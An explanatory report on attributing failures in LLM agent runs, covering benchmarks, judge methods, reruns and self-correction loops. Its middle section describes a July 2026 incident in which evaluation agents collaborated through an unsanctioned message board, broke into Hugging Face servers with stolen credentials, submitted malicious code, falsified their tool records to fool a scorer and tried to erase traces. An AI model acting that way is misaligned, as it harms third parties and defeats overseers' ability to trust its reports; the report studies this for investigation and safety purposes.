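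In the airline run, these are different steps. Correcting the misreading at step 4 would have prevented the failure, so step 4 is decisive under the first definition. But the run could still have recovered after step 4, because the customer might have noticed the mistake at step 5 or the agent might have reread the fare data. Assuming the agent has no tool to reinstate a booking, recovery became impossible only with the cancellation at step 6, so step 6 is decisive under the second definition. If the agent could rebook the same seat at the same price, the decisive step under that definition would be the refund at step 7.

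The first definition never gives a later step than the second. At least one continuation still succeeds just before *t*\*, and none do after it, so a different action at *t*\* could have saved the run. The earliest such correction is therefore at *t*\* or earlier.

The two answers are useful for different repairs. To stop the agent from misreading fares, a developer has to work on step 4, perhaps by changing how the tool presents the data. A run-time check should go at step 6, the last chance to prevent the harm.

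Chen and colleagues also consider the agents' roles. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it pass, the researchers attribute the failure to the second agent, because the run was recoverable until then. If the airline had an agent that reviewed every cancellation, the researchers would blame that agent for the lost seat.

"Unrecoverable" can also mean two things. Barke and colleagues look for the first unrecoverable failure, but their annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent *did* not recover. Chen and colleagues ask when the agent *could* no longer recover. On the airline run, the annotators' rule gives step 4. On one run that is also in Who&When, their rule led to a different label. Who&When marked an error from which the agent in charge had recovered by handing the work to another agent. The run failed only after the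 agent in charge later invented a file path. Scores from benchmarks with different labelling rules are therefore not directly comparable.

Some failures have no decisive step under the second definition. If the airline agent had passed the customer to a human colleague without cancelling anything, the right cancellation would still have been possible at the end. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call such a failure an *omission*. They replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs by an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. After each step, they checked whether the correct actions could still bring the database into the right final state. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained an action that made this impossible. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, it was 63.3% in retail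 and 87.4% in telecom support, so the 11.1% may mainly reflect a weak agent that often gave up.

### Three ways to read a trace

The simplest method is to give a judge the whole trace and ask it to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. This takes one request, but the judge can overlook the decisive step in a long trace.

The step-by-step method reveals the trace gradually. After each step, the judge decides whether that step contains the error, and the search stops at the first yes. If every request includes all the earlier steps, a search through *n* steps involves reading

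1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

steps, which is 5,050 for a trace of 100. Early false alarms are also a problem. If the judge wrongly says yes to 5% of harmless steps, it reaches an error at step 30 only 0.95²⁹ ≈ 23% of the time. In the airline run, the judge could catch the misreading at step 4 by comparing it with step 3, but it would have to decide without knowing about the refund.

The third method is a binary search, in which the judge decides which half of the trace contains the error, then splits that half again until one step is left. A trace of *n* steps takes about log₂ *n* requests, or seven for 128 steps, but the judge has to be right every time. If it is right in 90% of the splits, it finds the step in only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of cases. In the airline run, the first split separates steps 1 to 4 from steps 5 to 8. The misreading is in the first half, but all the visible damage is in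 the second, so a judge that looks for the damage will choose the wrong half.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods on 220 failed runs from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with access to the correct answer or test result for each task. They also tested an agent that could list all outputs and open individual steps as needed, with and without the ability to rerun part of the task.

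| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Narrowing by halves | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Agent that looks up steps | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same agent with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The method that needs the least computation beats the other two fixed procedures, and halving does worst, as expected given that its errors compound. This ranking may depend on the length of the run. The step-by-step method had been the best at finding the step on Who&When, and Chen and colleagues think it did worse on their runs because these are longer, averaging 20.5 model calls for Captain-Agent compared with 9.6 in Who&When.

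The judge's accuracy also depended on when the error occurred. In Magentic-One's runs, it found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early planning mistakes often have no visible effect until much later. Developers probably need the most help with these errors, since a person reading backwards from the failure would reach them last.

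### Checking a trace against extracted constraints

AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of constraint violations in addition to the trace. It first converts the trace into a standard format. A language model then writes constraints, some based on the tool descriptions and any written rules, and others on what has happened in the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. Code runs the test where possible, and a language model runs it where the test concerns meaning. AgentRx records each violation with its evidence, and the judge uses the list to choose the first step that explains the failure.

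In one run, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's result and found a different number. For the airline run, a similar constraint could compare each fare description the agent gives with the database result, and it would find a violation at step 5. Another could check every cancellation and would find a violation at step 6. Neither would flag step 4 unless the model had written down its misreading, so the judge would still have to infer that the error began there.

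Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx locates the step 75% more often, on average, than a Who&When prompt from earlier work that they adapted to their definition. A fairer comparison is with the same GPT-5 judge without AgentRx's additions. On 39 failed τ-bench runs, that judge found the step 29.9% of the time and AgentRx found it 42.7% of the time, a difference of about five runs. On 45 runs from earlier benchmarks, the rates were 51.9% for the judge and 61.5% for AgentRx. On 42 runs of a system that handles cloud incidents, they were 80.2% and 82.5%, and AgentRx achieved this small gain using a checklist of failure types without the constraints. Each AgentRx figure is the best of several variants tested on the same runs, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user should expect.

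The simpler version of AgentRx, which writes all its constraints at once, cost $0.18 per trace, and writing constraints accounted for about 81% of that. The judge alone cost $0.05. The more thorough version writes new constraints at every step and costs more, but it did better on long runs. For Magentic-One, it reduced the average distance between the predicted and labelled steps from 22.5 to 12.4. That is still far from exact, but it leaves a person with less to read.

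The method fails when a real violation is only a symptom of an earlier mistake. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned accordingly. AgentRx instead identified the cause as step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent. On the airline run, the equivalent error would be to identify the $480 refund as the cause. The refund breaks a clear rule, but it resulted from the misreading.

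### Accuracy on Who&When and since

Who&When appeared in May 2025 with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Naagarajan and Streif later showed that simple rules can find the decisive step about as often without reading the trace. Always picking the first step is right 15.9% of the time on the 126 runs from automatically generated systems, and always picking the last step is right about 12% of the time on the 58 runs from hand-crafted systems.

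Current models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 using a more elaborate method that represents the run as a graph of influences.

| Method | Step accuracy, generated systems | Step accuracy, hand-crafted systems |
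|---|---|---|
| Best fixed position | 15.9% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted directly | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The models now find about half of the labelled steps in the shorter runs and about a third in the longer ones. The ranking in the table is unreliable because Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to only 63 shorter and 28 longer test runs. With 28 runs, a score of 35.7% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Finding the agent that caused the failure is easier, and Opus 5 did so in 67% of the shorter runs and 82% of the longer ones.

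Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models encode more information about the error than they give in their answers. They studied seven small open models with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probe scores each step and predicts that the highest-scoring one is the error. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the runs from generated systems, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models often encode the right step without naming it in their answers.

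Part of this gap may also arise because the probes learned from labelled runs. They could pick up what annotators tend to call decisive, whereas the prompted models had no such examples. Naagarajan and Streif's judge, Mistral-Small-24B, matched 41% of the labels on one set of airline runs. After they explained that the label for an omission is the point where the agent gives up, it matched 85% on the same traces.

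Zheng and colleagues then tried to use the hidden information. Their method, *grafting*, identifies the parts of the model that attend most to the faulty step and uses the step they select to influence the parts that produce the answer. Grafting raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy on the generated systems from 14.3% to 30.2%. It requires access to the model's internals, and setting it up requires labelled runs. A developer who can send traces to a current commercial model would get better results by asking that model to find the faulty step.

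### What a full trace adds

Who&When's traces contain what the agents produced, but not the prompts and context each agent received. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the trace in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 cases. To measure how missing information affects attribution, they removed information from their own traces and repeated the test with the agent that looks up steps.

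| What the trace contains | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its configuration | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces improved step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%. Inputs made the largest difference, and they matter most for finding the exact step. This is probably because an agent's role is often enough to suggest which agent was responsible, while identifying the step requires knowing what the agent had been given at that moment.

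In the airline run, for example, suppose the database returned the correct fare class at step 3, but the scaffold cut that field when it shortened the result for the model. The model's outputs could be exactly the same as if it had misread the field, but the scaffold would be the cause, and retraining the model would not fix it. Only the recorded input to step 4 can show which of the two happened.

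Even with a full trace, the judge found the step that caused the failure more often when it was also given the right answer. Without the answer, its step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. An airline investigating a complaint should therefore give the judge a reference answer if possible.

### Testing a cause by rerunning the task

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and a label may itself be only a plausible story. To test a causal claim, an investigator has to change the suspected step and let the run continue. The effect of an error at step *t* is

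effect = P(success if step *t* is corrected) − P(success if step *t* stays as recorded)

The second term is necessary because agents behave partly at random. If the run often succeeds even with the error left in place, a successful rerun after a correction proves little.

The table gives invented results for 20 reruns of the airline run from each starting point. The reruns use a simulated customer and a copy of the booking system, so they don't affect real bookings.

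| Where the rerun starts | Successful reruns of 20 |
|---|---|
| After step 4, with the misreading left in | 2 |
| After step 4, with the fare read correctly | 19 |
| After step 5, with the misreading left in but the true fare class in the message | 17 |
| After step 6, with B cancelled | 0 |

Correcting the misreading raises the success rate from 10% to 95%, which supports step 4 as the cause under the first definition. The last row supports step 6 under the second definition, but no number of failed reruns can prove that *every* continuation fails. Twenty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The stronger evidence for step 6 is that the agent has no tool for reinstating a booking.

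The third row addresses the objection that several steps may share responsibility. An honest message at step 5 would also have prevented the failure in most cases, because the customer would have objected. So the failure required both the misreading and the false message, and a developer could prevent it by fixing either. This seems to be common. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the 143 annotated agent traces in TRAIL contain more than one marked error. A developer who labels only one step as the cause can miss other places where a repair would work. Reruns can be used to measure how well a repair works at each step.

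Experts also disagree about which steps to blame. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened experts independently labeled every step of 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. The researchers argue that benchmarks with one correct answer therefore understate what language models can do. They propose ranking steps by the share of annotators who blame them.

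Some of this disagreement comes from the annotators' instructions. In and colleagues deliberately did not tell their annotators what a correct strategy would be. Chen and colleagues gave theirs a precise definition, and the first independent labels reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A definition helps, but people still disagree about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Reruns can settle some of these disagreements. If the agents usually succeed after starting with code, that choice did not doom the run.

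Evidence from actual reruns is still limited. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent proposed up to three candidate steps and described what each should have produced. It then replayed the run up to each candidate, altered the input to avoid the suspected error, and observed the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, about seven more runs out of 220. Because the reruns stopped after three steps, they could show that the agent's behaviour improved over those steps, but not that the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose a short window because randomness in later steps would blur the comparison.

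Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, ran a more complete test. They studied agents that train a small language model to score well on a benchmark. In 1,338 traces, the agents changed their training strategy in only 2.1% of the transitions between training runs. This may have held back their scores, or they may already have been using the best strategy available. To find out, the team branched runs from a saved checkpoint, gave one branch a single human instruction to switch strategy, and let the other continue as before with the same remaining budget. The redirected branch did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. This is good evidence that keeping the old strategy lowered the scores, but it doesn't show that any switch would have helped, since a person chose the new direction.

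Researchers can also avoid disputed labels by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserts a fault. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *AgenTracer* trains an 8-billion-parameter model on data from both planted faults and altered reruns. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

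Models find some planted faults easily. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro out of its tests because models already score close to the maximum at attributing those failures. On natural failures, the best models still miss about half or more of the labelled steps. Planted faults may be more conspicuous than natural ones, and their labels are also cleaner, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models' errors and how much from the annotators'. An airline could test a judge on its own agent's runs by planting misread fares in copies of successful runs, then checking how often the judge names the altered step and how often it blames the refund instead.

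## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face attack from agents' records

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, first had to identify which runs were part of it. Some of the agents had also falsified parts of their own traces. Failure-attribution benchmarks, by contrast, start with a collection of failed runs, presented one trace at a time.

The attack grew out of a test of hacking ability that OpenAI began on July 7, 2026. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks, since the benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. While looking for other ways to pass, agents discovered that they could leave messages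 for each other in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this unsanctioned channel by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI writes in its own technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

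Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely in the hope of learning how their submissions would be checked, rather than to get the answers. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to compute the hidden strings. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their traces and reject any string obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the computed strings.

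### Six days with the records

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but relied mainly on two sets of records.

| Record | Contents | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | About 1.2 million entries, including some 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages | Messages that agents sent by other channels |
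| Traces | About 1,300 runs with the models' raw reasoning, often many millions of tokens long | Times of single actions, stretches lost in resets, the ends of some runs |

The board has far more entries than messages because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The same part of the package store held another 18.8 million entries. The investigators examined these with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they were not messages, although over 90% of a random sample related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

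The traces had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so nobody could tell from them which of two agents had acted first. The investigators reconstructed the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in the result of a command that prints the date. If entry *a* has the known time *t*ₐ and a later entry *b* has the known time *t*_b, the estimate for an entry *k* between them is

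*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ)(*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

The formula assumes that every entry takes equally long. Suppose the airline's trace had times only for step 2 (10:00) and step 7 (10:05). The formula would put step 4, where the agent misread the fare, at 10:02. But if the customer took four of those five minutes to reply at step 5, the misreading happened before 10:01.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 hidden times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test understates the method's error because known times tend to cluster, and errors are larger where they are sparse. The timeline is therefore reliable for the hour in which the attack spread, but less so for deciding which of several agents made a discovery first.

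Other parts of the record were missing entirely. The software sometimes reset an agent's container, the closed environment in which its commands ran. A reset erased recent entries from the trace and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent came across messages it had written but did not remember. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board.

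### How much of the activity the traces covered

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 traces, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could not tell what this search had missed. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the trace of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the matching trace for only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

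The investigators were prepared to publish with this limitation stated, but OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 traces chosen by a simpler rule. The new set included every ExploitGym run from July 7 to 13 whose trace mentioned the board's location. The investigators then repeated the test with 100 new messages, leaving out pieces of files.

An AI agent found the exact tool call that wrote the message in 93 cases. In six more it found the probable author but not the action, mostly because the trace ended too early or a reset had erased that stretch. It found no author for one. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it apparently counts one message twice.)

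Of the 100 sampled messages, 99 came from agents in the collection, and METR concludes from this that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The traces include the action that produced the message in 93 cases, so they contain a bit over 90% of the activity. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 94.6% to almost 100% for the 99% figure and from 86% to 97% for the 93% figure. "Well over 95%" is therefore slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, but the improvement on 30% is beyond doubt.

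The test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because both the sample and the rule for selecting traces depend on the board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within the package store. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR's scans suggest that these exchanges were a small minority of the communication, but the scans covered only agents that had also used the main board.

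The wider collection filled in details and also showed that agents had succeeded in falsifying their traces, which the investigators did not learn until the third visit.

### Tool records that agents had falsified

In at least 96 traces, or about 7%, agents had falsified tool records so that the trace showed a different command or result from what had happened on the machine. Agents developed the techniques together and shared them on the board. All the cases METR found were small, easily recognised tests, such as replacing a harmless output with an obvious marker, and the preparations were visible earlier in the trace.

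The agents did not try to hide any of this in their written reasoning, where they described the tests and their purpose. In the cases METR saw, that purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, not a human reader. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their traces, and earlier counts with looser criteria came to about 50%. A separate scan for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning found none. The raw reasoning was therefore better evidence on this question than the records of commands and results, which agents had learned to alter. But an agent that wanted to deceive people might not be so open in its reasoning.

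Agents probably falsified more than 96 traces. The scan that found those 96 missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the board, and an earlier scan for deception did not detect the practice.

METR cannot rule out that some agents falsified their records more subtly or on a larger scale. It considers this unlikely because the gap between an obvious test and a forgery that leaves no sign is wide, and METR would expect to have seen attempts in between. This argument is reasonable only if the scan would have recognised such attempts, and it missed even some of the crude ones. Planting falsified results of varying subtlety in copies of clean traces would show how much the scan catches.

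Many agents also wanted to edit their existing traces to remove signs that they had seen the computed string. They edited the log files they could reach, but the investigators' traces came from a different recording system, and METR saw no successful changes to those traces up to July 13. The copy of the message board is somewhat less reliable, because OpenAI made it on July 20 and agents had administrator rights over the system that stored the messages by July 19. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, because the attempts it found to delete messages had failed and agents had little reason to alter them.

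A hash chain would not have exposed these results, because they were false from the start. The equivalent in the airline run would be a trace in which step 6 shows the agent cancelling booking A, while the booking database shows that it cancelled B. Hugging Face's own records allow a similar comparison for parts of the attack. Hugging Face says it cut off the attackers' access on July 13, which matches the agents' traces. OpenAI adds that Hugging Face's investigation had independently found the address of OpenAI's package store and an outside storage account that the agents used.

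### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not have read this material in six days. Even at one million tokens per trace, 1,300 traces would take one person roughly 65,000 hours at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents. An outside team with an ordinary account could not have repeated the analysis. It used about $400,000 in credits, or some $300 per trace, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit on the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them access without its filters for cybersecurity topics, which had interfered with the work at first.

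The investigators ran twelve scans over all the traces, each for one behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to warn a human. For every stretch of a trace, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the traces where necessary, and wrote reports. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these scans. The analysis agents also matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them. This let them reconstruct projects that had passed through dozens of runs, which no one could have recognised by reading single traces.

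The quality of the analysis was uneven. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. The scan for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The agents did not alert anyone in any of these cases. The investigators merged attempts to alter traces and attempts to trick the scorer directly into one category because a classifier was so poor at separating them. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several scans. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

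METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. This consistent bias is harder to deal with than random errors, which can be estimated from a sample. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, instead suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had obtained approval from other agents on the board. LLM judges are similarly swayed by an agent's written reasoning when they decide whether a run succeeded. In this investigation, the bias could make the agents look more innocent than they were, or their cooperation more impressive.

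Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved were based on it, and nearly all the others were based on an unreleased research model. OpenAI reports that one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server and that another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The investigators were therefore asking a model to report on misconduct by copies of itself, using traces full of agents persuading each other to cooperate. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

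This affects some findings much more than others. The size of the board and the text of its messages do not depend on Sol's opinion of the agents. The count of 96 falsified traces is also fairly safe as a minimum, since a charitable reader would be more likely to miss cases than to invent them. The weakest findings are those where Sol reported little or nothing, above all that agents hardly ever reasoned about deceiving humans, because a charitable or dishonest analyst would have reported the same. OpenAI researchers told METR that their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but that work was unfinished. Another developer's model could have reread a random sample, though OpenAI would have had to let it process confidential reasoning.

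### Where OpenAI's report overlaps

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, August 26. The two accounts largely agree on the course of the attack. In both, agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10, ran their first commands on its servers on July 11, and lost access by July 13. They differ on some details. METR describes an agent that found two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI describes one that found 14 and shared them on the board. METR and OpenAI may be counting different things.

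The agreement between METR's and OpenAI's reports is weaker confirmation than it appears, because METR's evidence came from OpenAI, and OpenAI had METR's drafts and used the investigation to inform its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for the technical details of the break-in.

The accounts differ most on motive. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations, and writes that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR puts more weight on the scorer. Its analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive they found. They tagged information about the scorer, or access to it, in 97 cases, and solutions or other agents' traces in 89. The scorer was the main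 motive in about 60% of cases, and solutions or traces in about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap because an agent could want another agent's trace either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions.

OpenAI's description is not wrong, but it leaves out what an evaluator most needs to know. Better protection of the answers would remove the temptation if agents wanted solutions. But if they wanted to deceive a scorer they expected to read their traces, announcing a check of the traces without securing them gives agents a reason to falsify them.

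### The dispute over access

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before the investigation began. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the role of the benchmark. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response, as well as the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13.

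The period under investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. The period formally began on June 26, but they saw only one trace from before July 6.

One could argue from METR's own standard that these terms were too restrictive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the investigation, METR had set out what independent researchers would need after a serious incident.

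| What METR had called for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the research model |
| Complete traces | About 1,300, nearly complete for the board's users in the agreed period |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Scans of the training data | Not part of the investigation |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report, but readers cannot verify this.

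METR took no payment beyond the free credits, but it acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR writes that this pressure influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way and shared more than a thousand traces that it attested were unredacted. It also gave them broader data after their test showed that its initial selection covered less than a third of the attack. Their ability to find this gap is good evidence that the arrangement allowed real scrutiny.

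But the investigation covered what the agents did in one week, not how they came to behave that way. OpenAI reports that agents had already built a message board during training runs in May, and that the research model behind most of the attack was trained while such a board was available. Training may therefore have rewarded agents for using it. The July traces cannot show whether it did, and the investigation did not include the training records that might.

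## Improving an agent from its own past runs without retraining it

Past runs can shape an agent's later behaviour through training, but it is quicker to change the text the model reads and leave its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as they are. The change takes effect with the next request, and a developer can read the new text and delete it if it does harm. This text may be a criticism of the answer the agent has just drafted, a reflection on a failed attempt, or a note for later tasks.

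### Three loops

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write an answer to a task, critique that answer and revise it.

1. The model writes a draft *y*₀.
2. The model reads *x* and the latest draft *y*ₜ, and writes feedback.
3. If the feedback contains a signal to stop, or after at most four rounds, the loop returns *y*ₜ.
4. Otherwise the model reads the task with all drafts and feedback so far, writes *y*ₜ₊₁, and goes back to 2.

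The prompts call for specific feedback on a passage to change and how to change it. When the task was to reverse a text's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with such feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none. The loop stores nothing after the task ends.

*Reflexion* (2023) improves an agent's next attempt at the same task. It takes the task and the trace of the last attempt as input, and evaluates that attempt using a score from the environment, a test or a judge.

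1. The agent attempts the task with its earlier reflections in the prompt.
2. The critic scores the attempt. If it passes, or no attempts are left, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise the model reads the trace and the score, and writes a reflection on what went wrong.
4. The software stores the reflection, and the agent tries again.

The list of reflections stays short. A version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps three and drops the oldest.

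Other methods, such as the early ExpeL (2023), carry lessons over to different tasks. They take a stream of tasks and a store of notes, which may be empty at first.

1. The agent reads notes from the store and does the next task.
2. A critic, either the true outcome or an LLM judge, labels the trace as a success or a failure.
3. A model turns the trace into new notes.
4. The software adds them to the store, and the loop continues until the tasks run out or a developer freezes the store.

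*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) writes step-by-step procedures from successful runs and shows the agent all of them. *ReasoningBank* (2025) writes general strategies from both successes and failures, and shows the agent only those most relevant to its task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) maintains a long playbook of detailed advice. In *GEPA* (2025), a model reads traces, diagnoses problems and proposes a new prompt for the agent, which GEPA then tests. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts with different strengths so that it can combine their lessons, and it stops when it has used up its budget of runs.

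In the airline run, a critic reviewing the draft message at step 5 could catch the misread fare class if it compared the draft with the database result from step 3. Reflexion would help in a simulation that resets after each attempt, but a real customer would already have lost the seat after the first attempt. For later customers, the airline could store a note such as "quote the fare class from the database before you cancel".

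### When revision helps

Suppose a share *a* of an agent's answers is right. Revision spoils a share *b* of the right answers and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones. The new share of right answers is

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Take 1,000 answers with *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2. Revision spoils 70 of the 700 right answers and repairs 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 69%, even though the reviser repairs errors at twice the rate at which it creates them. If the agent keeps revising at the same rates, then after *t* rounds

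*a*ₜ = *a*\* + (1 − *b* − *c*)ᵗ(*a*₀ − *a*\*), with *a*\* = *c*/(*b* + *c*)

In the example, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, then 68.3%, and approaches 66.7%. An agent that started at 50% would rise towards the same limit. Revision therefore helps only agents whose accuracy is below *a*\*. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for a single question. Over a mixed set of questions, *c* probably falls from round to round, because the reviser fixes the easy errors first.

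Revision raises an agent's accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones, which is hard for an agent that is already accurate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model that answered 94% of questions correctly repaired 16.7% of its errors without outside help. To gain from revision, it would have to spoil fewer than 0.167 × 0.06/0.94 = 1.1% of its right answers. Two less accurate models repaired more of their errors, GPT-3.5 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The few errors a strong model makes are likely to be hard ones, so these higher rates don't show that the weaker models are better at revising.

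### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

If something outside the model reports which answers are already right, the loop can stop there, so *b* is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how much earlier results depended on such feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They let models revise their answers up to twice. In one condition the loop ended as soon as the model's answer matched the benchmark's correct answer, and in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

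| Model and test | First answer | Correct answer stops the loop | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When GPT-3.5 stopped revising as soon as its answer matched the correct one, it fixed 35% of its wrong math answers. Without this signal, every gain turned into a loss. If GPT-3.5 still fixed as many errors, it must have changed about 13% of its right answers to wrong ones to end up at 74.7% accuracy.

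The common-sense questions have five options each, which makes the stop signal even more useful. An agent that is told twice that its answer is wrong, and each time guesses at random among the remaining options, would correct half its errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 57%, so most of its gain could have come from ruling out wrong options.

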